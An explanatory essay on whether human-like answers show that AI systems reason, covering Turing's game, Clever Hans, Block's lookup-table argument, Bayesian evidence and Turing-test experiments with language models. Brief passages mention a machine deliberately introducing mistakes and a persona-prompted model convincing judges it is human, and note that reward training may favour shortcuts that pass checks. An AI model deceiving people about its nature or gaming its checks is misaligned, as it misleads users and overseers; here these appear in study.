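# Human-like behaviour as evidence of reasoning in AI systems

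## What reasoning and human-likeness are, and how tests came to mix them

Reasoning is, roughly, getting from premises to conclusions that follow from them. Human-likeness is how closely a system's outputs, errors or explanations match those of people. A system can have either without the other, but human-likeness is among the oldest evidence that people have offered for reasoning in machines. If a program answers as a person would, makes the mistakes a person would make, or gives an explanation that sounds like a person's, it is natural to suppose that it also reached its answer as a person does. That may be true in a given case, but the supposition treats human-likeness and reasoning as the same property.

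Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. According to the news site Transformer, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to improve their reasoning. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

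Researchers disagree about what "reasoning" means. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that most definitions describe thinking about something logically and systematically, but that in practice researchers have come to use the word for a format of output, the chain of thought. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) is more permissive, treating some reasoning as a behaviour that a system can carry out by imitating the principles of reasoning without understanding them. Researchers can run a test without settling this dispute if they use a narrower notion of reasoning.

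### Valid inference, and three things a test can measure

An inference is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. For example:

> All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. So all whales breathe air.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must follow from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" is valid. It remains valid if "can fly" replaces "breathe air", although it then has a false premise and a false conclusion. "All whales breathe air, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals" is invalid even though every statement in it is true, because the same form would prove that sparrows, which also breathe air, are mammals. Much of science and daily life relies on induction, where the premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Inductive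 arguments are judged by how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

A test of reasoning might measure whether the answer is correct, whether the argument is valid, or whether the answer depends on inference. A system can easily meet one of these standards without meeting another. For example, it can correctly answer that whales breathe air because it has learned from many sentences about whales. This is surface pattern matching, which means producing an answer from features that usually go with it, such as familiar wording, instead of from what the premises imply. Asked for an argument, the same system might reply that all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air. That argument is valid, but the system might have copied it too. An experimenter has to change the premises to find out whether the answer depends on them. If the second premise becomes "no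 mammals breathe air", the answer that follows is no. If the original premises are kept but an invented animal replaces whales throughout, the answer is still yes. An answer depends on inference if it changes when new premises logically require a different answer, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

Højer puts nearly the same idea into mathematics. Let κ(y | x) be the probability that a model continues the text x with y, and let t(x) be a rewording of x that keeps its logic. The model's predictions for x and t(x) should lie within a small distance ε of each other. Where a rule such as modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q") leads from x to y, the model should also satisfy κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ small. A large ε means that irrelevant details change the model's predictions, and a large δ means that it often fails to draw the conclusion. Højer doubts that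 even good values would amount to reasoning, since they would only show that the model's predictions are stable. That is a fair objection to using the word "reasoning", but the measurement is still useful, because a system that had merely memorised its answers would fail the condition on δ when given new premises.

Most benchmarks record only whether the answer is correct. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Measuring AI Reasoning* and use real test questions to show how little a correct answer can require. One question calls for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer, "appeal to ignorance", has to be recalled because it can't be worked out. In another, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A test-taker can choose correctly just by associating "people"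 with "populated".

The third example does seem to call for inference. A study finds that a special programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and someone concludes that a similar programme for all children would do the same. The test-taker has to find the flaw. According to the answer key, the investigators did not know that many of the children had already received some other education. Even this question stops testing inference if it, or a close variant, was in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

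Human-likeness adds another dimension, and it varies independently of validity:

| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | All whales are mammals; all mammals breathe air; so all whales breathe air. | All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly. |
| **Not human-like** | A computer's proof that perfect play in draughts ends in a draw, by a search through trillions of positions. | A program that solves college-level mathematics problems gets 1+1+1+1+1+1+1 wrong. |

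The argument about roses fails because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Many people accept it anyway because its conclusion is believable, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Jonathan Schaeffer produced the draughts proof, which no person would write or could read through. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, cites it as a case where analysis of the algorithm settles the matter. The failed sum comes from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), which collects errors of this kind. Someone who judges by resemblance to humans will accept everything in the top row and reject everything in the bottom row, and so will be wrong about the roses and the draughts.

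In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig already separate human-oriented AI, which imitates human abilities, from rational AI, which is judged by some principled measure of performance. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) discusses this distinction and points out that a rational system could be quite unlike human intelligence.

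### Turing's game and the exams that followed

Tests often fail to make this distinction even though it is in the standard textbook, partly for historical reasons. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it because studying how people use the words would reduce it to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would then be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

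Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and so might fail the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. He was therefore treating success in the game as a sign of thought, while accepting that failure would prove little.

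Turing also saw that mistakes can help a machine win the game. Perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so a machine built to play would "deliberately introduce mistakes". In his specimen dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, and he may or may not have intended it, but it would help a machine pass as human.

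The game lets the interrogator ask follow-up questions, which many later tests do not. Turing likened it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the writer replies that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner then objects that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question changes the premises a little to check whether the answer changes accordingly, which is fairly close to testing whether the answers depend on inference.

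Hernández-Orallo thinks that Turing meant the imitation game as a philosophical tool for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that later readers mistook it for an actual test. A contest called the Loebner Prize began staging the game in 1991, and researchers still run versions of it with language models.

Meanwhile, other evaluators used existing tests for people. Evans's program ANALOGY (1968) solved geometric puzzles that were once common in American IQ tests, and *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes it as the first AI program to tackle analogy-making directly. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that could handle three types of nonverbal question. It scored at or slightly above the human average of 100 on nine of twelve "IQ tests" from books and websites, according to *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ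 Test* (2015), which adds that it is very unclear whether those tests were properly calibrated. Hernández-Orallo notes that Sanghi and Dowe did not consider their program intelligent.

School and professional exams came next. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 with results on a couple of dozen high-school tests and the bar exam, and later work with Microsoft showed the model passing parts of the United States medical licensing examination. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes these results alongside a small experiment by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She asked GPT-4 for a stable way to pile up a marshmallow, a full glass of water, a toothpick and some pudding in a bowl, and it put the glass on top of the marshmallow. Models have improved a great deal since, and researchers still give them exams. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) is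 a field experiment in which language models take a graduate economics exam.

Hernández-Orallo traces the expectation that a bar exam can measure a machine's reasoning to a definition of AI by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. But a machine may be able to do such a task by some means other than intelligence, so its success doesn't show that it is intelligent.

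Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. In a 2025 keynote lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives the example of a benchmark for analogical reasoning, which has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict analogical reasoning more generally. For an IQ test or a licensing exam, the evidence that scores predict a broader ability comes from people, who cannot memorise a large part of the internet. A test can therefore have good construct validity for law students but poor validity for language models.

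### Performance and competence

Low scores are no easier to interpret than high ones. The psychologist Firestone borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on a task, which in a test means its score, and competence is the ability the task is meant to reveal. Performance can fall short of competence, as when a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" blurts out "I swimmed yesterday".

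Comparisons between different kinds of mind have made this mistake before. Babies might drop their toys because they do not know that objects fall, or only because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. In other cases, the difference remains after a fairer test. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

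Firestone applies the same analysis to image-recognition networks. Some of these networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". Such a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "some grey bars on a swirling background", so its odd labels do not prove that it sees nothing as people do. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than they would by chance. The restricted list was an auxiliary demand, something a task requires that is not part of the ability being tested.

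Other differences remained. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on simple visual relations, and all nine performed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and Firestone could find no auxiliary demand that would explain the gap. He concluded that the difference was deep, at least for networks of that type.

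### Clever Hans

The best-known case of a high score with the wrong explanation is a horse named Hans. In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten was exhibiting him daily, free of charge, in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also appeared to spell, tell the time and name musical notes. He could be stubborn, and he tapped faster when the number was large, as though impatient to finish. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Well-known zoologists were convinced, partly because Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away.

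That September a commission of thirteen men investigated the horse and reported that it had found no tricks. It had asked only whether anyone was deliberately helping him, but many people took the report to mean that Hans could think.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that the commission had not. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) says he began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that no person present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8 per cent of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew both numbers.

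Pfungst also varied what the horse could see. He fitted Hans with large blinders, stood to one side and asked for a number he knew. Hans gave the right answer in 6 per cent of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see Pfungst, and in 89 per cent of the 56 trials where he could. Von Osten's side had explained Hans's failures with questioners who did not know the answer by saying that he sensed their ignorance and lost respect for them. That cannot explain this gap, because Pfungst knew the answer each time. Discomfort from the blinders cannot explain it either, because Hans wore them in both sets of trials.

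The size of the blinders mattered. An earlier set had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen round the edge. He was right in 72 per cent of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual help.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and torso slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and several refused to believe it.

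Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate, and that the higher mental processes on display "are those of the questioner". He did credit the horse with the ability to detect movements far too small for the average person to see, which nobody had been testing for.

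## Arguments from theory: why resemblance does not establish inference

Pfungst traced Hans's answers to the people standing in front of him. Blinders were enough to expose this because Hans had to see those people every time he answered. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a case that would be harder to detect, in which a machine takes its answers from people who finished their work before the conversation began. He used it to argue that two systems could behave alike, and would continue to do so whatever anyone said to them, even though only one was intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having any thought or reason at all, so the argument applies directly to reasoning.

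### Block's lookup table

Block starts by giving his opponents the best definition of intelligence he can find. Turing let a human judge decide, but a judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine, or accept an unintelligent one, as some people did with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Block therefore drops the judge and asks only whether the replies are sensible. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without already assuming some notion of intelligence, but he lets his opponents use the word. He also defines intelligence by capacity instead of performance, because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent. The resulting definition is that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

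He then describes a machine that meets the definition:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and an hour limits the length, so the number of strings is huge but finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing they might imagine a particular speaker, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
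3. They record these strings on tape.
4. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this for the hour.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone could type, so it is intelligent by the definition. But it only searches and copies, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

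Block argues that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as a child's are. This is his reply to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. In the lookup table, by contrast, people have worked out each reply.

Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. People stop thinking Jones is a genius when they learn this, so we already take method into account when we call someone intelligent.

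The table would even pass a test that alters the premises to check whether its answers depend on inference. The programmers foresaw every change an interrogator might make to the argument about whales and stored the right answer for each version, so the machine answers correctly without inferring anything. Passing the test therefore can't strictly prove that inference took place. How much that matters in practice depends on whether anyone could build such a table.

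### Block's Martians

Block argues that a machine can be intelligent without working as people do, even if its internal processing matters. In another thought experiment, people meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then find that the two species think by very different mechanisms. The difference might resemble that between two engineering designs, one that applies rules of inference directly to English sentences and one that first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit. The translation takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such a difference that the Martians are unintelligent.

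Block's examples of the Martians and the lookup table are compatible because his condition only rules out certain kinds of process, such as looking up every reply, as sources of intelligent behaviour. It does not require one particular kind, so his argument does not support the claim that a language model cannot reason because it does not work like a brain.

Block admits that he cannot say much about what the lookup table lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing and suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles. He points out that we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better one. A counterexample is enough to refute a definition, but it gives little help with systems that are neither lookup tables nor Martians, such as language models.

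### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block has misread his own example. Ben-Yami holds that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in saying that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

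For this to work, the machine must at some point give itself away by what it says or fails to say. It never does so within the hour, because Block stipulates that every reply is sensible, but after an hour its table of replies runs out. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. But a person stops because of death or exhaustion, while the machine stops because nobody wrote any more replies for it.

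Block accepts that if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, people could probably converse indefinitely and his lookup-table machine could not. He adds that we can only decide what to ignore by distinguishing memory from motivation, and both from the ability to use language, which means talking about what is inside the speaker. That seems right. A long enough conversation would reveal the difference between the machine and a person, as a behaviourist would hope, but explaining the difference still requires some account of how each produces its replies.

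### How fast the table grows

Block roughly estimates the table's size by supposing that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The number of possible strings is then (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Block points out that a branching tree would save space, because conversations with the same opening could share it and the programmers would need only one reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, so the total would fall from 10^1500 to (10^15)^50, or 10^750, which is still far too large to be practical.

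Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and calculates how long a conversation a given amount of storage could cover. He assumes speech at 200 words a minute. English is fairly predictable, so he counts only 5 bits of information per word, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table grows about 100,000-fold with every second of talk. If a device can store N bits, it can cover a conversation of

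t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Because t grows with the logarithm of N, even an absurd amount of extra storage buys very little time:

| Storage | Longest conversation covered |
|---|---|
| A ball one mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| The whole universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10^-35 metres across) | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |

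A store the size of the universe would also be useless, since a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber requires signals to travel no faster than light, the limit on conversation length falls to 26.9 seconds, even at the impossible density of one bit per Planck volume. Shieber concludes that such short exchanges are not Turing tests and that the objection from memorising machines fails.

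Block had already answered that his lookup-table machine needs only to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics. This answers Shieber only on the question of what intelligence is. It gives no reason to suspect that an actual machine is a lookup table after an hour of good conversation with it.

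### What a conversation can prove about the inside

Shieber drew the same distinction in an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). There he accepts that Block is right in principle and asks what passing the test can still show. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where one party questions another and becomes convinced of a claim without seeing a conventional proof.

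Suppose Peter says two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one, shuffles its dots and asks Peter which it was. He can work it out if the structures differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

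Shieber applies similar reasoning to a general ability. A system counts as having the ability if it would answer at least half of all possible questions well. A judge asks it k randomly chosen questions and accepts it if it answers at least three-quarters of them well. The probability of accepting a system that lacks the ability is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation for passing a long test. A complete lookup table would have the ability and could pass, but limits on storage rule it out. Passing a long enough test therefore shows that the system is not internally reading its answers from a complete list.

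The calculation requires the judge to draw questions at random from all possible questions. Nobody draws benchmark questions this way, so a high score on them does not support the same conclusion.

Many systems could also fall between a complete lookup table and a reasoner. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. *The Mimicry Trap*, by the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, applies this point to language models. The model Llama 3.1 70B is about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot have stored all of that text, but it can still have memorised particular passages and test questions. Gilestro also points out that a file-compression program exploits patterns in text without understanding any of it.

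### A pass as evidence

Passing a test may be evidence that a system reasons, even if it cannot prove it. James Moor proposed this in the 1970s, in an exchange that Shieber recounts. A critic named Stalker replied that such evidence supports whatever explains the pass best, and he thought that "it is following a computational procedure" was a better explanation than intelligence. Shieber doubts that we can rank such explanations without begging the question. To compare them using Bayes' theorem, we would need to know how probable the pass would be on each explanation.

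Let R be the hypothesis that a system reasons. Let I be the hypothesis that it imitates, in the sense that it reproduces features of human answers without drawing inferences. Real systems may do some of each, but two hypotheses are enough to show how the evidence works. After a pass,

P(R | pass) / P(I | pass) = [P(pass | R) / P(pass | I)] × [P(R) / P(I)].

The term in square brackets, which compares the two chances of passing, is the likelihood ratio. Suppose P(R) and P(I) are equal. If a reasoner passes 90% of the time and an imitator 10%, the ratio is 9 and a pass raises the probability of reasoning from 0.50 to 0.90. If the imitator instead passes 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability rises only to 0.53. The reasoner's chance of passing is the same in both cases, so the pass is weaker evidence in the second only because an imitator would probably have passed too.

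The same arithmetic covers failures, and it covers reasoners like Block's Martians, which might draw sound conclusions in a way that no judge would take for human. All the figures here are invented for illustration:

| Kind of test | Reasoner passes | Imitator passes | P(R) after a pass | P(R) after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass by imitation | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Easy to pass by imitation | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
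| Human-likeness, where any reasoner would be Martian | 30% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.78 |

In the last row, seeming human is evidence against reasoning. Few people would expect quite those numbers for a language model, but anyone who treats human-likeness as evidence of reasoning assumes that a reasoner would be more likely than an imitator to seem human, and that assumption needs its own support.

A failure can also be uninformative. Early language models often answered "two" when asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Gilestro notes that these models received text in chunks of several letters and had no direct access to the individual letters. The question required that access, which is an auxiliary demand, so the error is weak evidence for or against reasoning.

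Running more tests helps only if they are independent. Ten independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability of reasoning from 0.50 to 0.76. But an imitator that passes one test of human-likeness will probably pass the next for the same reason, so ten such tests may provide little more evidence than one.

### Training on human text

A language model that only imitates reasoning is likely to seem human, because developers train these models to predict human writing. That writing contains sound arguments, but also bad ones, excuses, hesitations and popular misconceptions. A model that learned only the surface patterns of this writing would still produce human-like answers and mistakes. If a language model accepts the argument about the fading roses, it may share people's belief bias, or it may only have learned the pattern from the writing of people who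 have that bias.

Later stages of training can strengthen the effect. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, points out that human raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful and intelligent, so training a model on their ratings rewards the appearance of intelligence. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* describes a similar process for reasoning. Developers often begin by training a model on detailed step-by-step solutions written by people. They may then train a second model to predict which solutions human raters would prefer, and reward the first model for scoring well. If a chain of thought reads like a person's working, that is therefore partly a direct result of training.

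Developers also reward models when a program verifies their answers, which is often possible in mathematics and coding. This training favours correct answers however odd the working looks, so it does not push a model towards human-likeness. But it may also reward any shortcut that passes the check.

Training on human text is a confound, because it can produce the result a test looks for without the property the test is meant to detect. It greatly weakens the evidence from a human-like tone or mistake, but has much less effect on the evidence from a model correctly solving a problem whose solution nobody had written down. Gilestro asks readers to imagine finding one of today's language models on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He expects that many people would think the model more likely to be intelligent than they do now. The likelihood ratio supports this difference in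 judgement, because if the aliens had never seen human writing, copying could not explain why the machine answers as people do. Gilestro agrees that a system's history is real evidence, but doubts how much it can outweigh once evidence from behaviour and mechanism accumulates.

### The mimicry trap

Someone could use this confound to dismiss everything a language model does, a mistake Gilestro calls the mimicry trap. The mistake is to decide in advance that some kind of thing cannot have an ability, and then redescribe each sign of the ability as imitation, so that no evidence could count.

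Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 printers refused to believe that the poems were hers. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and never said what she would have had to write to change his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument, not the wrongs involved.

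He also describes an experiment in which Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a reward. When tested alone, the observers rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved. Exact imitation would have led them to the distant ball, so the experiment could provide evidence against the claim that they were only copying.

A person in the trap says that an imitator would have been as likely as a reasoner to produce any possible result, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no result can change the probability of reasoning. Gilestro's test is to ask sceptics what would make them concede. They must name something measurable, choose a standard they would also apply to people and animals, and commit to it before the results come in.

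Gilestro thinks that the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails to say what observation would show a language model processing meanings. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi holds that intelligence by definition requires processing meanings, and that language models process only the form of text. It follows that the models are not intelligent, whatever they do. Gilestro would withdraw the criticism if Floridi specified such an observation.

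Block denies intelligence to a machine that behaves perfectly, and his argument shows one of Gilestro's warning signs, an objection to mechanism. But anybody could check Block's reason by opening the machine and finding the tape. Gilestro allows that a single objection to mechanism can be sound, and he sets Block's machine aside for a practical reason: any system able to pass a rigorous test must be doing something more interesting than lookup. He needs this reason because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of environments, and Block's table, if it could exist, would seem to meet that definition, at least in conversation.

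The trap is a fault in certain arguments, so finding it does not establish that language models reason. Gilestro goes further and says that anyone who flatly denies that these models are intelligent must now provide evidence. He makes an exception for people who are undecided about a specific ability and can say what would persuade them.

### Whether imitated reasoning is reasoning

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* rejects the view, assumed so far, that imitation and reasoning are rival explanations. It argues that a model imitating the way people think aloud can use its own text to break a problem into parts, try an approach, detect an error and try again. On this account, the model can arrive at information it did not start with, which is much of what we want from reasoning. The paper adds that people learn to reason in the same way. Children copy others before they grasp any principles,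 and adults often use methods they could not justify. The paper recommends asking whether a machine's reasoning is "human-level" instead of "human-like".

The argument that a model's human-like behaviour comes from human examples is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the model is reasoning. A pupil who learned long division by copying her teacher is still dividing when she solves a new problem. Similarly, if a model has learned a valid procedure and applies it to new premises, it doesn't matter that it learned the procedure from human examples.

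The argument is weaker where the paper says that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". Block's programmers could store pages of working on their tape along with each answer, including false starts, and the machine would then simulate reasoning perfectly. The paper's definition seems to exclude this machine, since it requires a reasoner to solve problems "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity". But whether that capacity belongs to the machine or to its programmers depends on how the machine produces its answers, so by this definition reasoning is not purely a matter of behaviour.

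The paper also describes simulated reasoning as brittle, because a model without common sense can take one wrong step and carry the mistake through to its answer. People do this too, so a wrong step is compatible with the model having reasoned, though badly at that point.

### The case for going beyond behaviour

Konigsberg takes nearly the opposite view. A model can produce the same output by combining general principles, recalling a similar question from training or exploiting a quirk in the wording. A benchmark records the output but not the mechanism that produced it, so a score of 90% does not establish that a model reasons. That claim needs separate evidence. We manage without such evidence for other people because we already know a lot about them, including that they have nervous systems and childhoods like ours. We lack that background knowledge about a machine, so the argument has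 to rest entirely on its behaviour.

Konigsberg compares the study of AI to psychology before the late 1950s, a period when behaviourists refused to discuss inner processes. Psychologists later made progress by finding ways to infer them. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether they showed the same object or mirror images. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees, which suggested that people were rotating one figure in their minds. In an earlier experiment, Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a "wug" and then two of them. The children said "wugs", a word they could not have memorised, so they must have been applying a rule.

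These examples are good, but they also show that Konigsberg overstates the case. Konigsberg says that evaluation based only on inputs and outputs cannot, even in principle, reveal the process in between. Yet Berko recorded only what children said, and Shepard and Metzler recorded only answers and response times. Konigsberg treats tests with altered questions as going beyond the behavioural framework, although they too record only answers. The argument does establish that a score on a fixed set of questions provides little evidence about process, but carefully chosen behaviour can provide quite a lot, as Shieber's calculation also suggests.

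Konigsberg asks people who believe a model reasons to say what evidence would count against their view, as Gilestro asks of sceptics. If nothing could count against the claim, whether a result on an altered question, a failure on a new kind of problem or a discovery inside the model, then the claim is a stipulation rather than a finding.

### Observations that would separate these positions

Konigsberg proposes comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. A system that reasons by combining principles should find the first kind easy and may struggle with the second, and Konigsberg expects a memoriser to show the opposite pattern. That last prediction is doubtful, because a memoriser that recognises the wording of an old problem will tend to give the old answer, which may be wrong for the new structure. The errors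 would be more informative. A system that gives the answer to the original problem has probably recalled it, while one that makes a mistake in the third step of a new calculation has probably been calculating.

The important question for *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* is whether a model uses the text it writes. An experimenter can test this by changing one step of the working and checking whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the text is serving as the scaffold the paper describes. If the answer stays the same, the visible steps did not produce it, though the model may have drawn the inference internally. The paper cites an experiment in which meaningless filler worked as well as written steps, which is evidence against reading the text as a literal account of the model's reasoning.

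Looking inside a model could settle whether Block's objection applies to it. If researchers found a stored answer for each question, he would say the model was not reasoning, however well it performed. If they found a general procedure that worked on new cases, he would have no objection left, even if no human brain used that procedure. Someone who thought reasoning was purely behavioural would have to regard both findings as irrelevant.

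Konigsberg suggests that researchers also watch a model during training for sudden jumps in ability, or for a period in which performance gets worse before it improves. Children go through such a period when they learn a rule and start saying "goed" for "went". Steady improvement that tracks the amount of training data would fit memorising better. Neither pattern would be decisive, because a system can learn a rule gradually.

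Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that AI systems reason, if they hold that reasoning requires a grasp of meaning but will not say how a system with that grasp would differ from one without it. The disagreement would then be about how to use the word "reasoning", the kind of dispute Turing hoped to avoid.

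## Experiments with human judges: what passing as human measures

Researchers have staged versions of Turing's game for decades, and until recently judges nearly always identified the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges mistook a language model for a person more often than they recognised the real person. A journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment and is the most thorough test of this kind so far.

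### A three-party test

In each game, a judge exchanged text messages on a split screen with two witnesses, a person and a machine, who both tried to convince the judge that they were human. After five minutes, the judge had to pick the human and explain the choice. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judge and human witness, and played 1,023 games.

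Some earlier experiments used a simpler format in which the judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. A trusting judge could call every witness human, and every machine would pass. With two witnesses, the judge has to choose which one is human, so a judge who guesses will pick the machine half the time.

A machine could also reach 50% because the judges were not paying attention. As a control, Jones and Bergen included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which follows simple rules and plays a psychiatrist. People have long credited ELIZA with human qualities it lacks, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. If judges could not tell even ELIZA from a person, the test would be too insensitive to show anything about the newer systems.

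The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The "persona" set also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

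| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges did well enough against ELIZA to show that they were trying, but both groups did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

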